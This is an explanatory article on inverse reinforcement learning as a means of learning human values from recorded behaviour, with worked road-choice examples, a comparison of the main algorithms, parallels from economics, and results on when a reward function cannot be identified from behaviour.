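# Learning human values from recorded human behaviour: data sources and curation for inverse reinforcement learning

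## What does it mean to learn values from records of behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Computer scientists first wanted it for machines that learn a skill by watching an expert. Since the mid-2010s, some have had the larger goal of letting AI systems learn human values from existing records of behaviour in books, films, online videos and the logs of online services. How far that can work depends at least as much on what the records contain as on the algorithms.

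Suppose Ana can walk to work along the main road (20 minutes) or the river (25 minutes), and she nearly always takes the river. Her *state* at any moment is everything about her situation that matters to the choice, such as which corner she has reached, what time it is and whether it is raining. Her *actions* are the moves she can make from there, such as turning left towards the water. A *trajectory* is one morning's walk, recorded as a sequence of states and the action she took in each. Her choices over many mornings follow a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Her *reward function* gives each state and action a number for how good it is to her, perhaps subtracting points for every minute of walking and adding some for the view. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next (the footbridge is sometimes shut) make up a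 *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of a task in this field.

Rewards are immediate. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell describes a person in a garden who gets a positive reward for smelling a rose and a negative one for pricking a finger. How good it is to be in the garden depends on the rewards still to come, which differ greatly between someone about to marry and someone about to start a long prison sentence. A single action is therefore weak evidence of what a person values, because people put up with unpleasant steps for the sake of what comes later.

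In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, the learner (the system doing the inferring) receives the trajectories of a demonstrator, here Ana, who need not have meant to teach anyone. It then looks for a reward function that would explain the trajectories. Most versions do this by calculating how probable her actions would be under each candidate reward function.

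### Inferring, copying and comparing

Imitation learning copies a policy directly from pairs of states and actions, without inferring a reward function. It requires no assumption that the actions were optimal, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics.

Learning from comparisons uses different evidence. People compare two outputs, such as two chatbot answers, and say which they prefer, and the learner fits a reward function to their choices. Someone has to ask for these judgements, so the method cannot simply run on an archive of old behaviour. Even so, a commenter on *Data for IRL*, a research summary from a Swiss summer programme on existential risk, expected comparisons to work better than IRL for anyone who wants to learn rewards at all.

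Inferring a reward function is harder than copying behaviour, but the reward function may still apply when the situation changes. Suppose the city opens a third route through back streets that takes 22 minutes. A copied policy has no entry for the new turning. A learner that has inferred a reward of −1 for each minute of walking and +8 for the river would score the river path at −17 and the main road at −20, which fits Ana's habit. It would score the back streets at −22, and so predict that she will keep taking the river path.

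Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history offers little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the car market would look under other rates. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a further reason for machines to learn values rather than copy behaviour. A software agent would never perform most of the actions in videos and books, so a copied policy would often be useless to it. Even when people and machines share a task, such as driving, the habits of a 1930s motorist transfer badly to a self-driving car.

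But the reward function may not carry over. Ana's habit fits a second function just as well, one that gives −1 per minute and −6 for walking beside the traffic on the main road. Under this function, the river path scores −25, the main road −26 and the back streets −22, so the learner now predicts that she will switch to the back streets. Her old trajectories can't show which function is right. Good performance doesn't prove that the learner has found the right function either. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even if it never recovered that function.

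### Desires, goals, norms and values

Suppose Ana leaves her usual path on Tuesday and walks down the street with the bakery. The recorded trajectory lists only the corners and turnings on her route, so it would be the same under any of four explanations. She may have smelled bread and given in to a momentary desire that she will regret by lunchtime. She may have had a goal, such as buying a birthday cake. She may have been following a social norm, because it was her turn to bring pastries to the office, a custom she privately finds silly. Or she may have been acting on a value she endorses on reflection, that people ought to keep small local shops alive.

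*Data for IRL* treats norms, temptations and manipulation as confounders, meaning influences on behaviour that a learner can mistake for values. It suggests observing the same person in many settings as one remedy. If Ana buys pastries only when colleagues expect them, the norm becomes the more likely explanation. This remedy seems sensible, but the post describes its own reasoning as armchair reasoning, and the remedy would help less in distinguishing a settled value from a desire that comes back every morning.

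So "the system learned what Ana wants" can mean at least three things. The learner may predict her behaviour, it may have recovered the goal she was pursuing, or it may have recovered a value she would endorse if asked. Learners often succeed at the first. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application of IRL, Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. This is strong performance in predicting and serving route choices, but it leaves open whether any of those travellers would rather be someone who cycles.

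Steinhardt and Evans go further and argue that predicting people's actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning their values. For example, a smoker might keep smoking in every scenario anyone could test and still not value smoking. They do think that people's choices tend to be closer to what they value when they put more effort into deciding, by thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying out the options first. On that view, predicting the choices people make under reflection would be enough to learn their values. Most records contain few such choices and seldom mark which ones they are.

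### Where the proposal came from

Inverse reinforcement learning began with a much narrower problem than learning human values. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. (Russell dates the idea to his 1998 paper.) They wanted to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Two of their three algorithms needed the demonstrator's entire policy as input, and only the third worked from a finite set of trajectories. They also immediately ran into Ana's difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. They used a heuristic to choose among them, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies.

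By 2015 Russell was proposing inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values in general. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he imagined a domestic robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind some round brown things in a noisy machine and then seem happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what humans value in the morning. He added that books, films and the web hold an enormous amount of information about what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". In an essay for the website Edge the same year, he counted most of what people have written, filmed or observed directly as data.

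Russell's strongest wording is in his slides. The third of three principles in his talk *AI: The Story So Far* is "The best source of information about human values is human behavior", and a deck hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2017) uses the same words. The third principle in his Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (June 2016) is weaker. It requires that a machine be able to learn about human values by observing human choices, but does not rank sources of information.

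Much of the promise in these passages, however, rests on people's reactions to actions, which are a different kind of evidence from the actions themselves. A film about a theft and a trial shows what the thief did and what the court thought of it. IRL as Ng and Russell defined it can use the thief's actions to infer the thief's rewards. The verdict, however, is a judgement of someone else's conduct, so it is closer to the comparisons people make between two outputs. Russell recognised this difference. His Edge essay calls our attitudes to actions crucial and likens the idea to customary international law, which rests on what states customarily do *from a sense of obligation*. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) broadens "behaviour" to include inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. That makes the claim harder to dispute but also less about IRL, since a person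 who issues a command has said what they want.

Russell acknowledged that learning values from behaviour is hard, because people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and they lose chess games without meaning to. He also doubted that silent observation was the best way to learn. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* he returns to the coffee example and argues that the owner should explain the steps, show the robot where the spare beans are, and let it try the machine even if the first cups are undrinkable. Standard IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching. He and his colleagues therefore proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game in which only the human knows the reward function but both players are rewarded according to it, so the human has a reason to teach. Russell was the most prominent advocate of learning from books and films, but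 in this theory a robot learns more from behaviour intended to teach it than from behaviour that happened to be recorded.

### Why records need curating

Steinhardt and Evans responded sympathetically to this programme. They agreed that any record of human behaviour is a potential data source, including Facebook's logs with their trillions of data points, YouTube, history books and literature. Their objection concerns the form of the data. An IRL algorithm normally needs a description of how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and observations already divided into states and actions. Data from a person parking a car can meet both conditions, because sensors can log the steering wheel and the brake and a simulator can supply the physics, but a history book or a YouTube clip meets neither. These sources give the learner only partial observations, so another model must first infer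 what the person did, which in a cockpit may be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls.

Steinhardt and Evans thought logs were more promising, since a company can store the page a user saw along with every click and scroll. Any task people do on a computer can be recorded the same way. But these logs leave out people who seldom use computers, and they contain little evidence of preferences about physical activities.

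The complaint was about the techniques of 2017, and part of it is out of date because software now recognises actions in video and text far better. But better recognition can't recover what nobody recorded. If a clip shows a person going through one door and never shows a second, no model can reliably infer that the person knew about the second door and chose the first.

*Data for IRL* states its conclusion in a heading, "IRL Needs Curated Data", but does not define "curated". The word can mean collecting behaviour on purpose or selecting from behaviour that already exists. To collect behaviour, a researcher might fit a car with sensors and ask a driver to park it well. The researcher decides what to record, and the driver can slow down, exaggerate or explain. But the driver also knows that someone is watching, and may park the way people think they should. Selection, such as keeping only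 purchases that people researched for a week, leaves the original behaviour untouched. However, it cannot supply alternatives or motives missing from the record, and whoever does the selecting needs some prior idea of which choices reflect values. Choosing a data source is also a form of selection. The paper warns that scraping social media is tempting because it is cheap, but would miss the many other settings in which people express what they care about.

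Different kinds of record give a curator different information. Information about a person's alternatives matters because an action shows a preference only relative to the other things the person could have done.

| Record | Situation | Action | Alternatives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Partly, as the writer describes it | In words, often summarised | Only if the writer mentions them | Often stated, by the person or a narrator |
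| Video | What the camera catches | Visible, but a viewer or model must identify it | Rarely | Rarely, unless someone talks about it |
| Platform logs | The screen, if the company stores it | Yes, as clicks and scrolls | Those on the screen | No |
| Collected demonstrations | Yes, as far as the sensors reach | Yes | Mostly, if the collector designed the task | Yes, though the collector usually set it |

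## How does an algorithm get from actions to a reward function?

Most IRL algorithms start with a guess at the reward function, compute how a person with that reward function would behave, compare the result with the recorded behaviour, adjust the guess and repeat. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents most methods as variations on this loop.

Predicting how a person would behave requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator always takes the best action, which causes two problems. If driving time counts against a route at all, the rule gives the slower of two otherwise equal routes a probability of zero, so the model can't explain even one driver who takes it. And if the reward is zero everywhere, every route is equally good, so no record could rule out that reward function.

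Noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often but make random errors, avoids both problems. Its usual formula is:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the value of that action to them, including any rewards it leads to later. The exponential function, exp, turns every value into a positive number. The sum Σ runs over every available action b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses higher-value actions. At β = 0 they pick at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action.

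Doubling β changes the predictions in exactly the same way as doubling every reward, so behaviour alone can't separate how much people care from how careful they are. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow the usual convention and fix the noise level at 1. The formula then has a handy consequence:

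log(P(a) / P(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b)

So if we know how often people take each of two actions, we can read off the difference in value between them.

### Two junctions

In an invented example, drivers choose between two roads that differ only in travel time. One takes 20 minutes and the other 25, and 88% of drivers take the faster one. The difference in value between the roads is log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, so each of the five extra minutes lowers the slower road's value by about 0.40.

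A second junction has the same driving times as the first, but the slower road runs along the coast, and only 70% of drivers take the fast one. The difference in value is now log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If these drivers mind a lost minute as much as the others do, the coastal view must account for the remaining difference of about 1.15. Dividing by 0.40 converts this to about 2.9 minutes of driving.

Neither junction alone could have separated the value of time from the value of scenery. The first has no scenery. We can infer from the second only that five minutes of driving outweigh the view by 0.85. That fits drivers who value a minute at 0.17 and don't care about the coast, but it also fits drivers who value a minute at 0.40 and the coast at 1.15, or a minute at 1.00 and the coast at 4.15. The calculation worked because the two choices differed only in scenery. It also assumed that the same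 kind of driver uses both junctions, which would be false if the coast road attracts tourists.

### From one choice to a sequence

A real drive is a chain of choices. The standard way to count the rewards still to come is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

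In the first line, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. V(s′) is the value of that next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

The second line assumes that the person will choose perfectly from then on. The "soft" Bellman equation replaces it with a line that fits noisy choices:

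V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

This soft maximum is close to the largest value when one action is clearly best, and higher when several actions are about equally good.

Suppose a driver leaving home can turn left onto a road that takes 20 minutes, or turn right and, after five minutes, reach a fork where either branch takes another 15. All three routes take 20 minutes, so with a reward of −0.40 a minute and no discounting, each has a total reward of −8. The ordinary Bellman equation therefore gives both turns a value of −8. The soft version adds log 2, or 0.69, to the value of the fork because it has two branches, so turning right has a value of −7.31. The choice formula then predicts that two thirds of drivers turn right and that each of the three routes gets a third of the traffic.

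In general, when the outcome of each action is certain, the soft equation makes a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(total reward). That seems reasonable for three distinct roads, but less so if the two branches are practically the same road, because whoever draws the map can then shift the predictions by counting one road as two.

### Maximum causal entropy IRL, step by step

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this method as the most popular formulation of IRL. In its basic form, the programmer first lists some *features*, which are measurable quantities that might matter to the demonstrator, such as minutes and scenery. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner has to find the weights. It proceeds as follows:

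1. Guess the weights. Zero will do.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for these weights, working backwards from the end of the task. This gives the policy the weights imply.
3. Run that policy forward and add up the features it accumulates on average.
4. Compare these totals with the totals in the recorded trajectories.
5. Raise the weight of any feature that the record contains more of, lower the weight of any feature it contains less of, and return to step 2 until the totals match.

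With 100 drivers at each of the two junctions, the record contains 4,210 minutes of driving and 30 trips along the coast. The weights below are for one minute of driving and for taking the coast road.

| | Minutes | Coast trips |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 4,210 | 30 |
| Weights 0 and 0 | 4,500 | 50 |
| Weights −0.29 and −0.02, after one adjustment | 4,188 | 19 |
| Weights −0.40 and +1.15, at the end | 4,210 | 30 |

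The first adjustment moves the coast weight the wrong way. Because the time weight is still zero, the learner can only account for drivers avoiding the coast road by treating the coast as undesirable. Once the learner also penalises travel time, its policy makes too few coast trips, and the coast weight starts to rise. At this step size, the weight takes several hundred more rounds to reach 1.15. Stopping early would produce a weight that wrongly suggests these drivers don't care for sea views.

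Step 5 follows from the choice formula. The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The log probability of a single choice is the reward of the chosen action minus log Σ exp(reward of b), summed over every available action b. If we raise the weight on minutes slightly, the first term changes in proportion to the minutes in the chosen action, and the second in proportion to the average minutes across all available actions, with each action counted by its predicted probability. The gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is therefore the observed amount of each feature minus the expected amount.

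The same holds for sequences. The log-probability of each action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q already includes the value of the next state, summing the log-probabilities over a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the starting state. Gleave and Toyer prove that the gradient is again the difference between the two feature totals. They add that the cancellation is exact only if the recorded transitions occur as often as the model of the world implies, so it is approximate for any finite record.

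The name comes from a different derivation that gives the same result. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy that matches the demonstrator's feature totals earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rests on this fact. But many policies match the totals, so the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) calls this "the least biased explanation of the data". That is true only relative to the chosen features, because maximizing entropy can't make up for a missing feature.

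"Causal" means that each choice can depend only on what has happened so far. Ziebart and colleagues' first version, from 2008, lacked this condition. It gave a bonus to places where the outcome is highly random, as Osa and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a safe path that always reaches a goal with a reward of 1, and a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. The shortcut's average reward is −49.5. The older model treats the lucky outcome as something a person can choose, with a penalty of log 2, so it predicts that a person who discounts the future enough will take the shortcut. A learner using that model would have to attribute drivers' avoidance of an icy road to something other than the risk.

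The flaw matters less where actions have predictable results. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues tested their approach on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. This is good evidence that the method predicts behaviour, but a road network is an easy case because a left turn nearly always leads to the street shown on the map.

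### Keeping every reward function that fits

Maximum causal entropy IRL returns a single set of weights, even when the record supports many. If the learner is given only the second junction and its weights start at zero, it returns 0.16 a minute and a slight dislike of the coast. Its output doesn't show that a strong liking for the coast would have fitted the record equally well.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every candidate reward function. It starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each candidate before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded behaviour under that candidate. In practice, the learner draws a large sample of reward functions from the result. At the second junction, the sample would stretch along a line, from the reward functions of drivers who ignore the coast to those of drivers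 who love it, showing that the data had not settled the question. Data from more drivers at the same junction would make the line thinner but not shorter. Only the prior or data from a different junction could shorten it.

A method can also assume a prior without stating it. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among reward functions amounts to picking the most probable one under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be zero or close to it. That assumption might suit a maze with one prize, but it seems strange when applied to a person's life.

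The Bayesian method also has drawbacks. The original version puts ordinary Bellman values into the noisy choice formula, so it allows for error at each step but assumes there will be none later. In the fork example, it would send half the drivers left and a quarter down each branch, although all three routes are equally good. Rawat and Rust call this tendency to favour paths with fewer branches "label bias". The method also takes a lot of computation, and Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple settings.

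### Doing without a model of the world

Step 2 of the loop requires a model of where every action leads from every state. Building one is feasible for a town's streets. But the number of states multiplies with every variable added, so ten variables with ten levels each make ten billion states. And for most of what people do, nobody can write down the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

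*Guided cost learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reduces the computation by training a policy for only a few steps after each change to the reward function. It then reweights the trajectories from this partly trained policy to approximate those of a fully trained one.

Adversarial methods make the comparison in step 4 by training two neural networks against each other. The policy acts in the environment, and the discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's pairs of states and actions from the policy's. The policy then trains to produce pairs that the discriminator misclassifies, the discriminator trains again, and the cycle repeats. In the original version, Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (2016), the process ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess.

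The algorithm doesn't need to be given transition probabilities, because it runs the policy and observes the results, but it has to do this in a simulator or in the real world. Engineers have simulators for driving and robot arms, but nothing comparable for the situations in a novel or a diary.

Another group of methods needs no simulator and relies on recorded transitions, the triples of state, action and next state. According to Rawat and Rust, these methods need many triples to give reliable rewards. They also assume that the demonstrators had correct beliefs about what their actions would lead to, even though the calculation includes no model of the world.

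### Why some learned rewards fail to transfer

Adversarial training can produce an excellent imitator but a useless reward function. Ho and Ermon's discriminator scores actions by how often the demonstrator takes them compared with how often the current policy does. How often either reaches a given state depends partly on the environment, so the scores reflect the training environment as well as the demonstrator's preferences. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) in which a simulated four-legged "ant" trained with Ho and Ermon's method failed completely after the experimenters disabled two of its legs.

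The driver example shows why. We can score each road at the first junction by the logarithm of the share of drivers who choose it, which gives −0.13 for the fast road and −2.12 for the slow one. Used as rewards, these scores reproduce the 88% exactly. But if roadworks add ten minutes to the fast road, the scores still predict that 88% of drivers will take it, because they don't depend on travel time. The reward of −0.40 a minute predicts 12%. Gleave and Toyer show that an adversarial method without further structure learns this kind of score when it works perfectly, so its reward function only records habit.

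Fu, Luo and Levine wanted what they called a *disentangled* reward. By the definition that *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates, such a reward leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics (rules for how actions change the world) in some range. Their method, *adversarial IRL*, splits the discriminator's score into two parts:

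score = g(s) + γ × h(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to represent the reward, and h to account for how promising each state is, which depends on the dynamics. After training, the learner keeps g and discards h. With this reward, the ant developed a new crawling gait after losing the use of two legs.

The guarantee behind this result holds only under strict conditions. The outcome of every action must be certain, the true reward must depend only on the state, and training must find the best possible solution, which it may not do. The states must also be linked in a particular way. In Gleave and Toyer's example, this condition fails on a checkerboard grid where every move leads to a square of the other colour, but holds if the walker may also stay put. They could not determine whether standard test environments meet it. For people, the hardest condition to meet looks to be that rewards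 depend only on the state, because people mind the effort of an action as well as where it leaves them. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely satisfy this condition.

Data from environments with different dynamics can also help an algorithm learn a reward that transfers. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert carries over to small changes in the dynamics. Their result for transfer to any dynamics requires at least two experts who have the same reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which dynamics to see next, and this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations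 it needed. Ordinary records rarely allow such a choice, although a bridge closure or rail strike may happen to provide data under different dynamics.

### The same model in economics

Economists had worked out much of this earlier in *dynamic discrete choice*, a field that took shape in the 1980s and estimates people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust show that the field's standard model is nearly the same as maximum causal entropy IRL, with the same choice formula and soft Bellman equation.

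Economists and IRL researchers interpret the randomness differently. Economists assume that each action has an extra reward that the person can see and the researcher can't, and that the person makes the best choice. If these hidden rewards follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice formula can be derived exactly. IRL researchers usually treat the same randomness as error, or build in a preference for acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust remark that, from an economist's point of view, it is unclear why anyone would have such a preference.

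Both readings predict the same frequencies of left and right turns, so those frequencies can't show which is correct, but the difference matters for learning values. Of the drivers at the first junction, 12% took the slower road. If they made a mistake, a helpful navigation system should steer them back to the fast one. If they had their own reasons, such as dropping off a child or avoiding a roundabout they hate, it should leave them alone. The choice of reading also affects how to interpret the extra 0.69 that the soft equation gave the fork. Economists would count this as a real benefit, worth nearly two minutes, because either branch might suit the driver's purposes that day. But if the randomness is error, the driver gains nothing from the second branch.

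Economists also have evidence that such models can predict what people do after a change. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin, who in 2006 fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and used it to accurately predict how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This is a harder test than predicting more of the same behaviour, though it doesn't show whether people endorse what they do.

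Estimated rewards can have large margins of error. With 100 drivers at each junction, the usual 95% confidence interval for the value of the coast runs from 0.41 to 1.88. Until recently, neither economics nor IRL could combine flexible reward functions with trustworthy intervals. Classical economic methods provide trustworthy intervals only if the researcher has specified the right form of reward function in advance, and flexible IRL methods generally provide none. In work first posted in 2025, Van der Laan and colleagues derive valid intervals for both fields while allowing rewards and dynamics of almost any form.

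Their method uses the logarithms of the observed choice probabilities, the same scores that failed after the roadworks. If the world hasn't changed, these scores misstate the value of every policy by the same amount. The error cancels when we compare two policies, so the researcher can measure how much better one is without finding the true reward function. The intervals still assume that the noisy choice formula is correct. They measure only the uncertainty from having too few drivers, so they would be just as narrow if the drivers systematically misjudged the traffic.

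### What the learner needs

All of these methods rely on information that the trajectories don't contain, such as the features. If nobody had recorded which road ran along the coast, the learner would have pooled the two junctions and found that 79% of drivers take the fast road. It would have put the value of a minute at 0.26, a third too low, and made wrong predictions at both junctions. A neural network can learn features from raw data such as images, but only if the images contain the relevant information. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from matching totals no longer applies once the reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features, although the method still appears to work well in practice.

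The learner also needs the list of available actions, because the formula divides by a sum over all of them. The list should leave out the coast road for any driver who doesn't know about it.

The learner also needs a model of the dynamics, a simulator, or enough recorded transitions to replace them. Someone usually has to choose the discount factor too. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions. For example, one driver may take the motorway to save time tomorrow and another because they like motorways, and their choices alone may not show which of them gives more weight to the future.

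Last, the learner needs a model of how people choose, and the model has to account for who made each choice. Suppose half the drivers at the second junction don't care about the coast and 88% of them take the fast road, while only 52% of the other half do. Overall, 70% take the fast road, as before. Treating the drivers as one group, the learner would estimate that the view is worth 2.9 minutes, when it is worth nothing to half of them and 4.8 minutes to the rest.

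Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, sort trajectories into groups while fitting separate weights for each group. They tested the method on a small grid with 20 unlabelled trajectories, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. The method was also meant to find the squares that neither walker was allowed to enter. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary squares that neither walker had happened to visit.

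## What would stay unknown even if all behaviour were recorded?

Suppose a learning algorithm has unlimited, error-free data, which includes how likely Ana is to take each action in each state, where each action leads and how she discounts the future. It can predict her perfectly, so more recordings would add nothing. Even if it also had the exact rule by which Ana turns rewards into actions, many reward functions would explain her choices equally well. Without that rule, any reward function would fit.

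### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose Ana can cross a bridge to an island, spend the afternoon on the beach and walk home. Each crossing is worth −1 to her because of the effort and the beach is worth 3, so the trip is worth 1 in total. Staying at home is worth 0. An altered reward function adds 10 for arriving on the island and subtracts 10 for leaving it. The outward crossing is then worth 9, the beach 3 and the way back −11, still 1 in total. As long as Ana has to be home by night, the extra 10 always cancels, so the true and altered reward functions predict the same choices.

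In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell gave the general formula for such changes, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Its usual name is potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, and R′ is the altered reward. The *potential* Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. In the example, the discount factor γ is 1, and Φ is 10 on the island and 0 elsewhere. A trajectory gains the potential of each state on arrival and loses it on departure, so only the potentials of the first and last states affect the total. The total reward of every trip from home to home therefore changes by the same amount.

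Engineers use shaping to add extra rewards during a machine's training without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and rescaling all rewards are the only changes to the rewards that leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. An IRL learner therefore can't tell a person's actual rewards from rewards that shaping could have added.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much is missing. With 1,000 states and 5 actions in each, a reward function consists of 5,000 numbers. The probabilities of the 5 actions in a state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only 4 independent numbers per state, or 4,000 in all. The reward function has one free number left for every state. For a noisily rational person with the noise level fixed at 1, their theorem becomes:

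r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Behaviour determines the first term, but we can choose any values V for the states. Each choice gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. Setting V to 0 everywhere gives the log-probability scores that failed after the roadworks in the driver example. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

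### When the bridge closes

The padding does no harm until the world changes. Suppose the city puts up a barrier halfway across the bridge, so that anyone who tries to cross ends up back at home. Under Ana's true reward function, each attempt now loses her 1 point and achieves nothing. But a learner that stored a padded reward for each state and action still has a reward of 9 for "at home, cross the bridge". A machine acting on those stored rewards would keep walking to the barrier and back, collecting 9 points each time.

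The shaping formula gives no reward for failed attempts. A walk that starts and ends at home gets Φ(home) − Φ(home) = 0. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under any dynamics, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that no policy can raise its total reward by going in circles. However, this holds only if someone recalculates the padding for the new destination, and the learner has no record of which part of the 9 is padding. It could instead store a separate reward for each place an action might lead, but then it would have no evidence about crossing the bridge and arriving at home, because that never happened while the bridge was open.

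Watching Ana after the closure would distinguish the true reward function from the padded one. Trying the bridge and staying in both leave her at home, so the two actions differ in value only by their immediate rewards. If she tries the bridge 27% of the time, the difference is log(0.27/0.73), or about −1, which matches the true reward function. Under the padded one, she would try it 99.99% of the time.

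Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can recover a reward function up to a constant if it sees the policies of two people who share that reward function but face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors. (Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choices.) But "sufficiently different" is a strong condition. If only the bridge changes, their equations tie the island's free number to home's and leave every other place's number as free as before. A change in the discount factor affects every state at once, so it can determine far more of these numbers. However, it would be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things, differ only in patience, and have known discount factors.

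The environments the learner sees also matter. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. Teaching a reward function in the first grid leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the second, but a reward function taught in the second works in both.

A known reward can take the place of a second environment. If we knew that Ana's reward for a crossing is −1, we could rule out the padded version. In general, the learner needs one such anchor for every state. Economists often supply these anchors by choosing an action, such as doing nothing, and assuming they know its reward in every state. Behaviour can't show whether the assumed rewards are right, because any other set of anchors would fit the same record.

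### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

A learner doesn't always need the exact reward function. If all the reward functions that fit the data would lead to the same result in a given use, the ambiguity is harmless for that use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse when this holds in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives their main findings for a learner with unlimited data and a correct model of how the person chooses.

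| Use of the learned reward function | If the person always chooses a best action | If the person is noisily rational |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Safe, if the person sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best | Safe |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Unsafe, except in trivial cases | Safe |
| Find the best policy after the dynamics or discount factor change | No guarantee | No guarantee |

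If someone errs in a known way, their behaviour shows both which action is best and how much worse the others are. Without errors, it would show only which action is best.

The bottom row holds even for tiny changes. Suppose Ana slips 1% of the time on a shortcut, and her choices show that taking it has an average reward of −1. She may get 0 for a safe walk and −100 for a fall, or she may get −2 for a safe walk and +98 for a fall. Both average −1. If colder weather raises the risk to 50%, the average drops to −50 with the first set of rewards and rises to +48 with the second. With more extreme rewards, one extra percentage point of risk would move the averages just as far apart. Skalse and Abate measure how differently two reward functions evaluate policies on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that after any change in the dynamics, reward functions that fitted the old data equally well can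 differ by the maximum of 1.

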